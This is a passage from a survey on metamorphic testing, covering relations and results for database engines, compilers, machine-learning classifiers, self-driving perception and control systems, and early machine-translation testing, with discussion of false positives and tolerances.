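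Language models can now propose relations for databases too. *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (Mang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents Argus, which uses a language model to write pairs of query templates that should always give the same result. To filter out invalid pairs, Argus keeps only those that a separate program can prove equivalent. It then fills the gaps in the remaining templates with thousands of different expressions to produce the tests.

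In one discarded proposal, the model added "c or not c" to a condition, presumably because the expression looks always true. But if c is null, the expression is null, and the query can lose rows. Argus found 41 bugs in five databases, including 36 logic bugs, and developers have fixed 27. One of the bugs, in TiDB, broke the rule that removing a query's results from themselves must leave nothing. It had been present since 2019 despite extensive testing with other relations.

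Lin, Chen and Wu (2026) use monotonicity relations instead of equalities in *ValScope*. For example, replacing an average with a maximum must never lower the result. They argue that equivalent queries often contain the same faulty operation and so return the same wrong answer, whereas changes like this one make the database perform a different operation. Their tool found 67 logic bugs in six databases in about a month, 61 of them within the first 24 hours.

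### Why an alarm is almost always a real fault

Four conditions keep false positives rare in these tests. The relation follows from the definition of the language. A program applies the transformation, so the meaning cannot change as it can when a sentence is badly paraphrased. The outputs can be compared exactly. Developers can trace each reported failure to a line of code and fix it.

The developers' verdicts on filed reports bear this out:

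| Study | Reports | Confirmed or fixed | Duplicates | Rejected | No verdict yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 195 | 147 | 35 | 0 | 13 |
| Mang and colleagues | 41 | 36 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Lin and colleagues | 67 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The researchers examined failures before reporting them, so the table does not give the share of false positives among raw alarms. Their accounts of building the tools do describe sources of false positives, and in each case one of the first three conditions did not hold.

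C leaves some operations undefined, such as adding two integers whose sum is too large to store. A compiler may do anything with a program that performs such an operation, so two versions of the program can give different outputs even if the compiler is correct. Deleting code that never runs cannot introduce this problem, but some of the randomly generated source programs already had it. Database testers also have to exclude functions that return random numbers or the current time.

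The program that makes the change can also be faulty. Orion uses a tool to record which lines ran, and this tool sometimes marked a loop as unused although part of it had run. Deleting such a loop could change the correct output, so Le and his co-authors made Orion check every statement inside a loop before deleting the loop.

Exact comparison fails for decimal numbers, which computers round. Orion tests only programs that use integers. Zhang and Rigger avoided very large and very small decimals, and they forced SQLite, which does not strictly enforce data types, to return the type they expected. After these changes, they saw no more false alarms.

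Many genuine alarms can come from the same bug, however. When Zhang and Rigger ran ternary logic partitioning on an old version of SQLite for 24 hours, it raised 103,103 alarms. They checked which alarms disappeared after each of the developers' repairs and traced them to 27 bugs, an average of about 3,800 alarms per bug.

### Faults that still pass

Suppose the shop's database swaps true and false whenever it evaluates "price > 10". The query for rows where the condition is true returns the pear, and the query for rows where it is false returns the plum, melon and mango. The fig is still in the third group, so the three results together contain all five rows and the test passes. Zhang and Rigger found a real fault of this kind in CockroachDB, which treated a certain false condition as true wherever it appeared in a query.

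They also checked their 24 logic bugs by hand and concluded that ternary logic partitioning could have detected 12 of them. This probably understates how many bugs the method can find, because other researchers had already used it on all five databases and developers had fixed many of the bugs it could detect. Some of the 12 bugs it would have missed were consistent errors, and others were in parts of SQL that the relation does not test, such as the commands that insert data.

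Compiler tests have the same weakness. If a compiler turned `2 * x` into `3 * x` at every optimisation setting, both versions of the example function would return 15 for the input 5, and Orion would report nothing. Orion can also miss a miscompilation confined to code that never runs, because that code does not affect the output.

A low rate of violations therefore does not imply a low rate of errors. DoltHub (2025), which makes the database Dolt, reports that Argus initially exposed one bug per 2 million tests, and one per 12 million after the company fixed the first bugs. The figures show that Dolt improved on these tests, but they exclude wrong answers that passed them.

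A proof can rule out errors that tests miss. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of every program they translate. Le and his co-authors found a few faults in its unproved parts but none in the proved ones. CompCert covers only part of the C language, though, and performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM.

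## Machine-learning classifiers

A tester can use the definition of C or SQL to work out what a compiler or a database should do, but a program that learns its task from examples has no such definition. One such program is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of several classes, such as "spam" or "not spam". In the training stage, an algorithm builds a model from a set of samples. Each sample has values for several attributes, also called features, and a label giving its class. The model then predicts the class of new, unlabeled samples.

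Neither training nor classification has a test oracle. Nobody knows in advance which model the training code should produce from a given dataset, or the correct labels of new samples unless people supply them. An obviously wrong prediction does not prove that the code is faulty, because correctly written classifiers also make mistakes. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, note that the cause may be poor training data, an unsuitable model or a coding fault, and that developers almost always blame the data. If the code is at fault, collecting more data will not help.

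### Relations over training data

A tester can treat training and prediction as a single program. Its input is the training data and one new sample, and its output is the predicted class. The tester changes the data in a way that should have a known effect, trains the classifier again and compares the two predictions.

Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing*, looked for relations of this type in machine-learning programs generally. Their six kinds, which Hasan (2009) lists in *Automatic Detection of Metamorphic Properties of Software*, are reordering the data, reversing it, adding a constant, multiplying by a constant, removing some data and adding more. Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, then wrote 11 relations specifically for classifiers.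 Five of them are:

- Renaming the classes: if "oak" and "elm" swap names in the training data, a prediction of "oak" must become "elm".
- Reordering the attributes: moving the columns around, in the training data and the new sample alike, must not change the prediction.
- Rescaling: replacing every value x with kx + b, where k is not zero, must not change the prediction.
- Adding an uninformative attribute: a new column with the same value for every sample must not change the prediction.
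- Duplicating samples: if the prediction is "oak", adding a second copy of every oak in the training data must not change it.

Xie and colleagues tested two classifiers from Weka, a popular open-source library. One of them, k-nearest neighbours, finds the k training samples closest to the new one and returns the most common class among them. To measure how far apart two samples are, it squares the difference in each attribute and adds the squares. (It then takes the square root, which does not affect which sample is closest.)

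Suppose that k is 1 and the new sample is a leaf 6 cm long and 4 cm wide. The training data contain three leaves:

| Leaf | Length | Width | Squared distance | Faulty program, length first | Faulty program, width first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 7 | 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Elm | 10 | 4 | 16 + 0 = 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Ash | 6 | 8 | 0 + 16 = 16 | 16 | 0 |

A correct program returns "oak". Swapping the columns only changes the order in which the program adds the squares, so the answer stays the same. Converting all lengths and widths from centimetres to millimetres multiplies every squared distance by 100, and the oak is still closest.

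The last two columns show the effect of a fault from the Weka study. The program overwrites the total with each new square instead of adding to it, so only the last attribute counts. With length first, it compares only widths and returns "elm". With width first, it compares only lengths and returns "ash". The two answers should be equal, so this is a violation.

An uninformative attribute can expose the same fault. If every leaf has the value 1 in a third column, the faulty program calculates a distance of zero to all three. If it then returns the first leaf in the list, its answer changes from "elm" to "oak".

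Rescaling only some of the attributes can produce a false positive. If a tester converts only the widths to millimetres, the squared distance to the oak becomes 1 + 100 = 101, while the squared distance to the elm remains 16. A correct program then returns "elm", which violates the relation. Xie and colleagues prove the relation for the case in which every attribute changes in the same way.

### Coding faults and unsuitable algorithms

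Some metamorphic relations hold for every correct implementation of an algorithm, so a violation proves that the code is faulty. Others only express what users expect, and the algorithm itself may violate them. Such a violation shows that the algorithm does not suit the user's needs, and correcting the code would not help. Software engineers call the first kind of check verification and the second validation.

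For example, a user might expect that if the program predicts "oak", deleting all the ash leaves from the training data will not change the prediction. Suppose k is 7 and the nearest leaves are three oaks, two elms and two ashes, so the program returns "oak". Without the ashes, the next two leaves join the nearest seven. If both are elms, the elms win by four to three, which breaks the relation even though the program has followed the algorithm correctly.

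The same relation must hold when k is 1, because the nearest leaf is an oak and stays the nearest. It must also hold for naive Bayes, the other classifier in the study, which scores each class by multiplying the class's share of the training data by the probability of each attribute value within the class. Removing the ashes does not change which remaining class scores highest. A tester therefore has to work out which relations must hold for each algorithm, and sometimes for each setting. Of the 11 relations, six must hold for nearest neighbours whatever the value of k, and eight for naive Bayes.

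### What the relations found in Weka

On randomly generated data, Weka's nearest-neighbour program satisfied all six relations it had to satisfy. It violated four of the other five, mostly because of ties. When several classes have equal support, Weka returns the one listed first, so renaming the classes can change the winner. If the researchers had treated all 11 relations as required, they would have wrongly reported these violations as coding faults.

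Weka's naive Bayes program violated four relations that Xie and colleagues thought it had to satisfy: rescaling, removing a class, adding an uninformative attribute and renaming the classes. One cause was that Weka rounds each value of an attribute to a multiple of the average gap between neighbouring values. For the training values 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10, the average gap is 2.67, so 2 becomes 2.67 and 5 becomes 5.33. If a tester adds 1 to every value, the gap stays the same and all five training values round to the same numbers as before. But a new sample with the value 3.5 becomes 4.5, and its rounded value changes from 2.67 to 5.33. This shift relative to the training data can change the prediction.

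Another cause was smoothing, in which Weka adds 1 to the number of samples in each class before calculating the class's share of the training data. With eight samples and six possible classes, a class with no samples gets a share of 1/14, or 7%, instead of zero. With small training sets, the program sometimes predicted a class that did not occur in the training data. The third cause was again Weka's rule for ties.

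These may not all be coding faults. Weka's rounding and smoothing are deliberate, and Xie and colleagues recommend making smoothing optional, not removing it. They also count the rule for ties as a defect in one program but not in the other. The violations prove that Weka's naive Bayes differs from the mathematical algorithm, but whether that is a fault depends on which algorithm the developers meant to implement.

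### Planted faults that accuracy misses

Xie and colleagues also planted faults in both programs and tested each mutant on 300 random inputs. They used only relations that must hold, which required setting k to 1 for some of the nearest-neighbour relations. The relations exposed 19 of 24 nearest-neighbour mutants and 20 of 26 naive Bayes mutants. In seven of the 11 survivors, the faulty line never ran during the tests. Excluding those seven, the relations exposed about 91% of each program's mutants.

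Individual relations did much worse, and their success depended on the algorithm:

| Relation | Nearest-neighbour mutants exposed (of 24) | Naive Bayes mutants exposed (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming the classes | 15 | 17 |
| Reordering the attributes | 4 | 14 |
| Rescaling | 0 | 18 |
| Adding an uninformative attribute | 6 | 12 |
| Duplicating samples | 0 | 12 |

Many mutants also passed ten-fold cross-validation, the check that machine-learning practitioners normally rely on. Practitioners divide labelled data into ten parts, train on nine, measure the error rate on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. On data with clearly separated classes, the original nearest-neighbour program had an error rate of 0.06%. The mutant that overwrites its total had an error rate of 1.55%, which is still too low to make anyone suspicious. Five faulty versions of naive Bayes had exactly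 the same error rate as the original, 0.07%. The metamorphic relations exposed all six of these mutants.

Relations over training data also miss some faults. A nearest-neighbour program that added the plain differences between attributes instead of their squares would sometimes choose a different neighbour, yet still satisfy all five relations in the table. The relations hold for many distance measures, so they cannot show that the program uses the intended one.

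### Image classifiers

Dwarakanath and colleagues tested two programs that classify images. The first recognises handwritten digits with a support vector machine, an algorithm that draws a boundary between classes and scores each image by its distance from the boundary. In the simplest version, an image x scores w · x + b, where training determines w and b. The scores for x, 2x and 3x, where every pixel is multiplied by 2 or 3, must therefore be evenly spaced. If the scores for x and 2x are 5 and 8, the score for 3x must be 11. Another version uses only the differences between the pixels of two images, so adding the same number to every pixel of every image must change nothing. The other two relations, reordering the pixels and reordering the training images, apply to both versions.

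The second program is ResNet, a deep neural network that sorts colour photographs into ten classes. Two of its metamorphic relations are exact because the program first adjusts each image to a standard average and spread. Making the same adjustment beforehand, or multiplying every pixel by a positive constant, must not change the result.

The other two relations are approximate. They require similar results after the tester reorders the red, green and blue values in all images, or rotates or reflects all images in the same way. A network could learn equally well from the rearranged images but might reach a somewhat different solution. The researchers therefore had to choose how much variation in the network's error measure to allow. They set the limit at 9, after correct programs had varied by at most 4.8. Any limit from 5 to 9 would have exposed the same number of mutants.

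The relations caught 20 of 28 planted faults, or 71%, but this figure overstates the method's effectiveness. Twelve of the faults were in the support vector machine, where the same six were planted in two versions of the program. All six made the program read the labels from the wrong column of the data file, and reordering the pixels exposed every one. For ResNet, the relations caught only 8 of 16 faults. They missed all four that altered the structure of the network, such as one that added extra channels. A network with the wrong structure can still learn, and it may respond to rearranged images as consistently as the intended one.

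### When training is random

A neural network usually starts training from random weights, so two runs on identical data give different models. A tester who trains once on the original data and once on the changed data cannot tell whether a difference comes from a fault or from chance. Dwarakanath and colleagues fixed the random seed, which made the runs repeatable on ordinary processors but not on the graphics processors that most developers use. They therefore trained on ordinary processors with a tenth of the images. Each run took about ten hours, and the 392 runs used 163 days of computing time.

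Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, accept the randomness and use statistics instead. They tested two programs that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. For each relation, they trained a program 30 times on the original images and 30 times on altered ones, then tested whether the two groups of models gave significantly different predictions for the same X-ray. The alterations included slight blurring, rotation by 180 degrees and scattered dots that imitate dust on the machine. (Testers of driving systems alter road scenes in similar ways.)

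The seven metamorphic relations exposed 12 of 14 planted faults, six in each of the two programs. The fault that survived in both made every trained network give the same output for every X-ray. A few labelled X-rays from healthy and sick patients would have exposed this consistent error immediately.

The study gives less information about false positives. Rehman and Izurieta checked that the alterations did not greatly affect the accuracy of the original programs, but they published no rate of violations for those programs. They compared predictions at a significance level of 5%, so about one comparison in 20 would appear significant by chance. With hundreds of X-rays and seven relations, a correct program could fail many individual comparisons.

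### Monotonicity and fairness

Testers can also use relations to check a finished model without retraining it. A monotonicity relation for a medical classifier might require that a patient's estimated risk not fall when a known risk factor rises. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, tried four such relations and one fairness relation on three models that predict heart disease. They used records of 303 patients from Cleveland, leaving 61 out of the training data for testing.

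By the usual measure, the models were good. If one picks a patient with the disease and one without it at random, the models rank the sick patient higher between 85% and 90% of the time. They still violated most of the relations for many patients:

| Change to the patient's record | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age up by 5 years | 0% | 33% | 39% |
| Resting blood pressure up by 15 | 67% | 31% | 49% |
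| Cholesterol up by 30 | 80% | 46% | 30% |
| ST depression (a warning sign in a heart trace) up by 1 | 87% | 77% | 77% |
| Sex swapped | 87% | 64% | 28% |

Logistic regression gives each attribute a fixed weight, so a higher value either raises the predicted risk for everyone or lowers it for everyone. In this case, the model had learned a positive weight for age but negative weights for cholesterol and ST depression. The model may have been unfit for use even if the training code was correct.

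The labels may also have been reversed. Wu and colleagues state that 54.5% of the patients had heart disease, but in the original Cleveland data 139 of 303 did, or 46%, and one widely copied version of the file has the two labels swapped. If the researchers used that version, the ranking score would not have revealed the mistake, because the test labels would have been reversed too. The monotonicity relations would have, since a model trained on reversed labels tends to treat warning signs as signs of health.

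Wu and colleagues also planted a fault by reversing the sign of every blood pressure reading, which changed the ranking score by less than 0.01. They report that the violation rate fell from between 31% and 67% to zero. But a separate filter had rejected every record because a negative blood pressure is impossible, so the relation was never tested. The filter detected the fault by checking each input on its own, and the experiment does not show that the relation could have detected it.

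A relation that seems medically obvious may have exceptions for some groups of patients. For a planned study of intensive care, Wu and colleagues have based 12 relations on sources such as clinical guidelines. They intend to have two or three doctors review each relation, then to revise or drop any with less than 80% agreement and check the rest against patient records. They had not yet taken these steps for the five heart-disease relations.

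The fairness relation is an invariance relation that requires the estimated risk to change by less than five percentage points when the patient's sex is swapped. However, heart disease is more common in middle-aged men than in women of the same age, so correct estimates may well differ. The relation expresses a rule about which information a model may use, and a violation does not prove that either estimate is wrong. A rule like this may be more appropriate for other decisions, such as whether to grant bail.

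A model can also satisfy the relation and still be unfair. A model that never receives the patient's sex passes automatically, but it can still treat men and women differently by relying on an attribute that differs between them, such as height.

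## Driving systems

Unlike a classifier, which chooses one of a few labels, a driving system outputs quantities such as a steering angle or a speed, and on most roads many slightly different values are safe. A tester comparing two outputs therefore has to decide how large a difference counts as a violation. The tester also has to alter the input, usually a camera image, without changing what a good driver would do.

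One or both of these problems arose in three early studies from 2017 to 2019. The problems remain, although the systems those studies tested are long out of date.

### DeepTest and the choice of tolerance

In 2016 the online school Udacity ran a competition for neural networks that steer a car from camera images. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017) tested three of the leading entries, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch. Each returns a steering angle of up to 25 degrees to the left or right. They changed the brightness or contrast of the images, blurred, shifted, enlarged, slanted or rotated them, and added artificial fog or rain. They also searched for combinations of these changes that would activate as many of the network's neurons as possible.

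The strictest relation would require exactly the same angle before and after the alteration, but it would flag harmless differences of a fraction of a degree. Tian and colleagues used a looser condition:

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human driver's steering angle for image i, θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images. The tester chooses λ, and a larger value allows larger errors.

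This condition compares the follow-up output with a known answer, the human driver's steering angle, instead of with the source output, so it is not purely metamorphic. It works only on labelled images, and it assumes that the driver's angle is still right after the alteration. However, it can catch some consistent errors. For example, a network that always steers straight ahead would fail this check on sharp bends.

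The researchers divided all steering angles by 25 to scale them from −1 to 1. On this scale, Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06. With λ = 1, the largest error allowed is √0.06 = 0.24, or about 6 degrees. With λ = 5, it is √0.3 = 0.55, or about 14 degrees. If the human driver steered 5 degrees to the right and Chauffeur steered 5 degrees to the left in the same scene with fog added, the 10-degree error would be a violation with λ = 1 but would pass with λ = 5, even though the car would be turning the wrong way.

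The number of violations for the three networks together fell steeply as λ rose:

| λ | Largest error allowed for Chauffeur | Simple alterations | Rain | Fog | Combined alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6° | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 |
| 2 | 9° | 6,778 | 2,650 | 6,503 | 1,026 |
| 3 | 11° | 2,414 | 1,483 | 5,452 | 930 |
| 5 | 14° | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 |
| 10 | 19° | 3 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 |

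Tian and colleagues chose λ = 5, examined the resulting 6,339 reports by hand and judged 130 of them, or 2%, to be false positives. The share was higher for simple alterations, at 27 of 330, or about 8%. Raising λ from 1 to 5 had removed about 99% of the reports for simple alterations. Many of the removed reports were probably harmless differences, but the researchers published no check of them, so it is unknown how many real errors they discarded to keep the false positive rate low.

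A second filter applied only to the simple alterations. Rotating an image by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle, so the researchers counted violations only if the alteration left the network's average error close to its original value (within 0.03 in the table above). This filter can hide a serious weakness. If slightly darker images ruined a network's steering on most roads, its average error would exceed the limit and the filter would discard every resulting violation.

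The total is also a poor measure of the number of separate faults. Rambo's behaviour in fog accounts for 4,112 of the 6,339 reports, and many of these may have the same cause, just as thousands of SQLite alarms came from a few bugs.

### DeepRoad and the realism of the images

In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that DeepTest's images look artificial. The fog resembles smoke over a darkened photograph, and the rain is just lines drawn across the picture, whereas real rain also wets the camera and blurs the view. When a network fails on such an image, the tester cannot tell whether the network or the image is at fault.

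The researchers generated snowy and rainy images with a neural network called UNIT. One part compresses a sunny image into a numerical code that describes the scene, and another draws a snowy image from this code. During training, a third part classifies images as real or generated, which helps make the generated images more realistic. UNIT is also trained so that translating an image into snow and back restores the original. It does not need photographs of the same road in both kinds of weather, so the researchers could train it on Udacity's sunny images and 2,000 frames from YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain.

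DeepRoad compares the network's two outputs directly, without a human driver's angle. If N is the driving network, x an image and τ the change of weather, a violation occurs when |N(x) − N(τ(x))| > ε. The researchers tried four values of ε on three Udacity entries, using two sunny recordings with 20,826 frames in all:

| Network and weather | ε = 10° | ε = 20° | ε = 30° | ε = 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
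| Autumn, snow | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Chauffeur, snow | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Rwightman, snow | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Autumn, rain | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur, rain | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman, rain | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Rwightman was the most consistent of the three, although the other two had ranked above it in the competition. In rain, Rwightman had 656 violations at a tolerance of 10 degrees and none at 40. Autumn had the same number of violations in rain at both tolerances.

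Such large errors suggest that Autumn failed completely on these images. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was because it does not use earlier frames. The test may also have contributed to the errors. Autumn calculates how the picture moves from one frame to the next, but UNIT alters each frame separately, so the generated rain may jump between frames in a way that real rain does not.

As evidence of realism, the researchers offered sample images that they found similar to real ones. They did not ask independent judges or estimate the share of false positives. The relation also has an exception for snow, where a car has less grip and may need a different steering angle. For this reason, Baresi, Hu and colleagues later left snow out of their tests in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024).

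### Extra points in Apollo's laser data

In *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, Zhou and Sun (2019) tested Apollo, the software in the Chinese company Baidu's self-driving vehicles, rather than competition entries. A laser scanner on the vehicle's roof measures the distance to surrounding objects and produces a cloud of more than 100,000 points per frame. Apollo first discards the points outside a region of interest, which consists of the roads and junctions on its map. A neural network then detects obstacles in the remaining points.

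Under this relation, adding a few points outside the region must not make an obstacle inside it disappear. The extra points could represent insects, dust or sensor noise. If O is the set of obstacles that Apollo finds in the original data and O′ is the set it finds in the altered data, then O ⊆ O′. The relation needs no tolerance and follows from Baidu's description of the software, so it is more like the exact relations for compilers than a comparison of steering angles.

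For simplicity, Zhou and Sun checked only that the number of obstacles did not fall. Their check therefore misses any case in which one obstacle vanishes and a false one appears elsewhere. For each number of added points, they used 1,000 frames that Baidu had recorded on real roads:

| Points added | Frames in which the number of obstacles fell |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 121 (12.1%) |
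| 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

In one case, adding 10 points to a lidar frame made a pedestrian disappear from Apollo's output. In another, adding 1,000 points, less than 1% of a normal frame, made three cars disappear.

A violation proves that Apollo made an error, but not that a car would have hit anything. Zhou and Sun did not test the part of Apollo that tracks obstacles from frame to frame, which might compensate when an obstacle is missed briefly, or the part that combines laser data with radar. They also scattered the points at random and did not measure how often real dust or noise has the same effect.

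Zhou and Sun reported the problem to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Eight days later, a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Baidu's team replied on 19 March, confirmed that the error could occur and suggested training the network on altered data. Zhou and Sun emphasize these dates and note that the Uber car carried the same type of laser scanner. But the result for Apollo is not evidence about the cause of the crash, because they had no access to Uber's software and the scanner's manufacturer said that its product could detect Herzberg clearly.

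Apollo's camera software has a similar weakness. Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, found that the software detected obstacles inconsistently when they changed the brightness of parts of a scene.

### Relations from traffic rules

The early studies relied on a few relations that the researchers devised themselves. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to derive relations from 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules. Each relation specifies a type of road, a change to the scene and the expected reaction. For example, the models turned the rule about red lights into the relation that a car approaching an intersection should drive more slowly if the tester adds a red light.

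Three experts mostly agreed that the relations matched the rules. They criticised one relation that requires a car to slow down when the tester adds a 50 km/h sign, which makes no sense if the car is already driving at 30 km/h. AutoMT therefore uses another model to describe each source scene, then selects a relation that fits the scene and the car's speed.

The source scenes were 384 short recordings from Germany and California. One image generator added objects such as pedestrians or traffic lights, another changed the weather, and a third model turned the edited picture into a short video. Automatic checks kept 41% of the German scenes and 48% of the Californian ones. They rejected the rest, usually because the requested change was not properly visible. Nine relations written by experts did no better overall, with 50% of the German and 39% of the Californian scenes kept, so the image generators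 were the main obstacle.

Liang and colleagues tested six driving networks that predict speed and steering angle. To pass a "slow down" relation, a network had to reduce its predicted speed by more than a margin based on how much the six networks' predictions varied. Depending on the network and the country, 9% to 28% of the follow-up scenes produced a violation, compared with 5% to 16% for the experts' nine relations.

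To find out how many of these violations were genuine, the researchers showed 118 pairs of scenes to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the network's reaction was reasonable:

| | Drivers saw a problem | Drivers saw no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| No violation | 19.0% | 36.9% |

Based on the drivers' judgments, about a third of the violations were false positives (14.8 out of 44.1), and the relations missed 39% of the bad reactions (19.0 out of 48.3). The relations' results matched the drivers' judgments on 66% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

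In one missed case, a network slowed down for a red light but did not stop. It passed because the relation required only a lower speed. In one false positive, a network failed because it kept its speed when snow appeared, although the drivers thought the road was safe enough. The drivers are not a reliable oracle either, since their chance-corrected agreement with each other was only 0.25.

These results are much worse than the 2% of false positives reported for DeepTest. The two studies used different relations, and Tian and colleagues judged their own tool's reports, whereas Liang and colleagues asked outsiders to judge theirs. The later figure is probably a better guide to what a tester should expect from edited road scenes.

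### Whole drives in a simulator

All these tests use recorded scenes, so the system's commands do not affect what it receives next. In a driving simulator, each command moves the car and changes the next image. A tester can then see some failures, such as a collision or a car leaving its lane, without knowing the correct steering angle at any moment.

Baresi and colleagues replaced the scenery in a simulator while the car was driving. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, repainted the surroundings as a forest, a desert or a dust storm and were meant to leave the shape of the road unchanged. A car that stays in its lane in the original scenery should also stay in it in the new scenery. Because diffusion models need seconds for each image, the researchers trained faster networks to imitate them. In 108 simulated drives, four lane-keeping systems failed 600 times,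 about 20 times as often as under the simulator's own weather and lighting conditions. In a second simulator with city traffic, the method exposed 25 red-light violations and 3 collisions by InterFuser, a more complex system.

A program compared the shape of the road before and after each change and rejected the image if the shape differed too much. The researchers checked this program against human judges, who reached a clear verdict on 87 pairs of images. The judges would have rejected 3 of the 51 pairs that the program accepted, and accepted 16 of the 36 that it rejected.

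An image can keep the road's shape and still look unrealistic. Of the three ways of repainting the scenery, the one that exposed the most failures also produced the images people found least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that such images may cause a driving system to make wrong decisions. Some of the 600 failures may therefore never occur on a real road. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a newer generator, Stable Diffusion XL, at a low strength and instructs it to avoid distorted or cartoonish content.

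An imperfect transformation can still expose a fault. Zhou and Sun describe a test in which researchers rotated everything around a simulated drone except the sun. In some orientations, a shadow fell on the landing pad and the drone had trouble landing. The scenes were not equivalent, but the failure showed that the drone's vision was too sensitive to light, and the researchers replaced the sensor.

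Developers can also use simulated drives to check updates. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of InterFuser through the same scenes, before and after changing the scenes by, for example, adding a pedestrian or altering the weather. Their tool searches for scenes in which one version violates a relation much more severely than the other. It starts from scenes based on recorded driving and penalises scenes that differ too much from these, which keeps the tests closer to what a car is likely to meet. According to *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), other testers often use relations only to validate behaviour and seldom to decide what to test next.

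### Driving models that take instructions

Some newer driving models accept instructions in ordinary language, such as "turn left at this intersection". A model that ignored its instructions would pass any test that only rewords them, because its behaviour would never change. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether behaviour changes when it should.

In one test, each scene ran twice from the same starting conditions, with a different instruction each time. Both instructions were safe and feasible but incompatible, such as turning left and going straight on. A program checked whether the model followed the instruction in each run. If every pair consisted of those two instructions, a model that always turned left would follow half of the instructions but never both in a pair.

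Most of the successes were one-sided in this way. In the CARLA simulator, for 93.2% of the main models' successful drives, the model did not succeed under the other instruction. In scenes reconstructed from real roads, the model Alpamayo 1.5 never collided or left the road and scored 97 out of 100 for progress along its route, yet it completed no pairs. You and colleagues also gave each instruction in three wordings. No model they tested in CARLA completed both halves of a pair in all three wordings.

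This test has an oracle for each drive, so it can detect more faults than a metamorphic relation could. Without the oracles, a tester could still require that the two drives differ. That would expose a model that ignores its instructions, but not one that turns left when told to go straight and goes straight when told to turn left.

### From violations to failures on the road

None of these studies compared a system's violations with its record on public roads. Two other studies provide indirect evidence, one on whether results from single images carry over to whole drives and one on whether results from a simulator carry over to a physical car.

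*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) compared a network's errors on individual images with its behaviour in simulated drives. The Chauffeur network had acceptable errors on the images in 75 of 90 scenarios, but in 57 of those 75 it strayed too far from the centre of the lane in the simulated drive. It failed both tests in the other 15 scenarios. Large errors on images reliably predicted poor driving in this experiment, but small errors did not rule it out. In one drive, errors of less than 1 degree added up until the car was more than 1.5 metres off centre. Every image in such a drive would pass under DeepTest's tolerance of about 14 degrees. However, the experiment measured errors against correct angles, so it does not directly show how well violations predict failures.

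The second comparison, *Mind the Gap!* (2021), used a car one-sixteenth of normal size on an 11-metre track and a simulated copy of both. Researchers applied the same digital distortions, including blur, fog and snow, to the camera images in both settings, testing 285 combinations of network, distortion and strength. The outcome was equally severe in both settings in 58% of the combinations, worse for the physical car in 27% and worse in the simulator in 15%. Passing in the simulator therefore did not guarantee that the physical car would stay on the track. The physical car drove at only 5 km/h, in a room without traffic or actual bad weather.

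Retraining on altered images does reduce errors on images of the same kind. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch on its original data plus two-thirds of a set of images with artificial rain and fog, then tested it on the remaining third and on the unaltered versions:

| Test images | Mean squared error before | Mean squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.10 |
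| Rain | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The network improved in fog and rain without getting worse in clear conditions. But the images all came from one recording, in which neighbouring frames look much alike, and the researchers divided them at random, so the network had probably trained on near-copies of many test images. The artificial weather was also the same in training and testing, so the network may have learned to cope with a particular image filter. Tian and colleagues did not test whether it steered better in real fog.

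## Language models on reading and classification tasks

Someone testing a driving system must decide whether an edited image still shows the same road and how far two steering angles may differ. The equivalent decisions are harder for text, because changing one word can change the meaning of a sentence, and two answers with no words in common can both be right.

### Machine translation

Researchers began testing language systems metamorphically around 2018, starting with machine translation. Testers normally compare a machine's translation with one written by a person. According to *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024), Pesu and colleagues were the first to use metamorphic testing to avoid the need for a human translation. Zhou and Sun took sentences such as "Tom likes Nike", replaced the name or the brand, and checked that no more than one word of the translation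 changed. Their method works only for sentences with this simple pattern.

*Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) proposed a looser relation for ordinary sentences. Replacing one word with another of the same type should leave the grammatical structure of the translation much the same. For example, Google Translate correctly translated both "I live on campus with smart people" and "I live on campus with cute people" into Chinese, but its translation of the sentence with "tall people" meant "I live on campus, I am tall."

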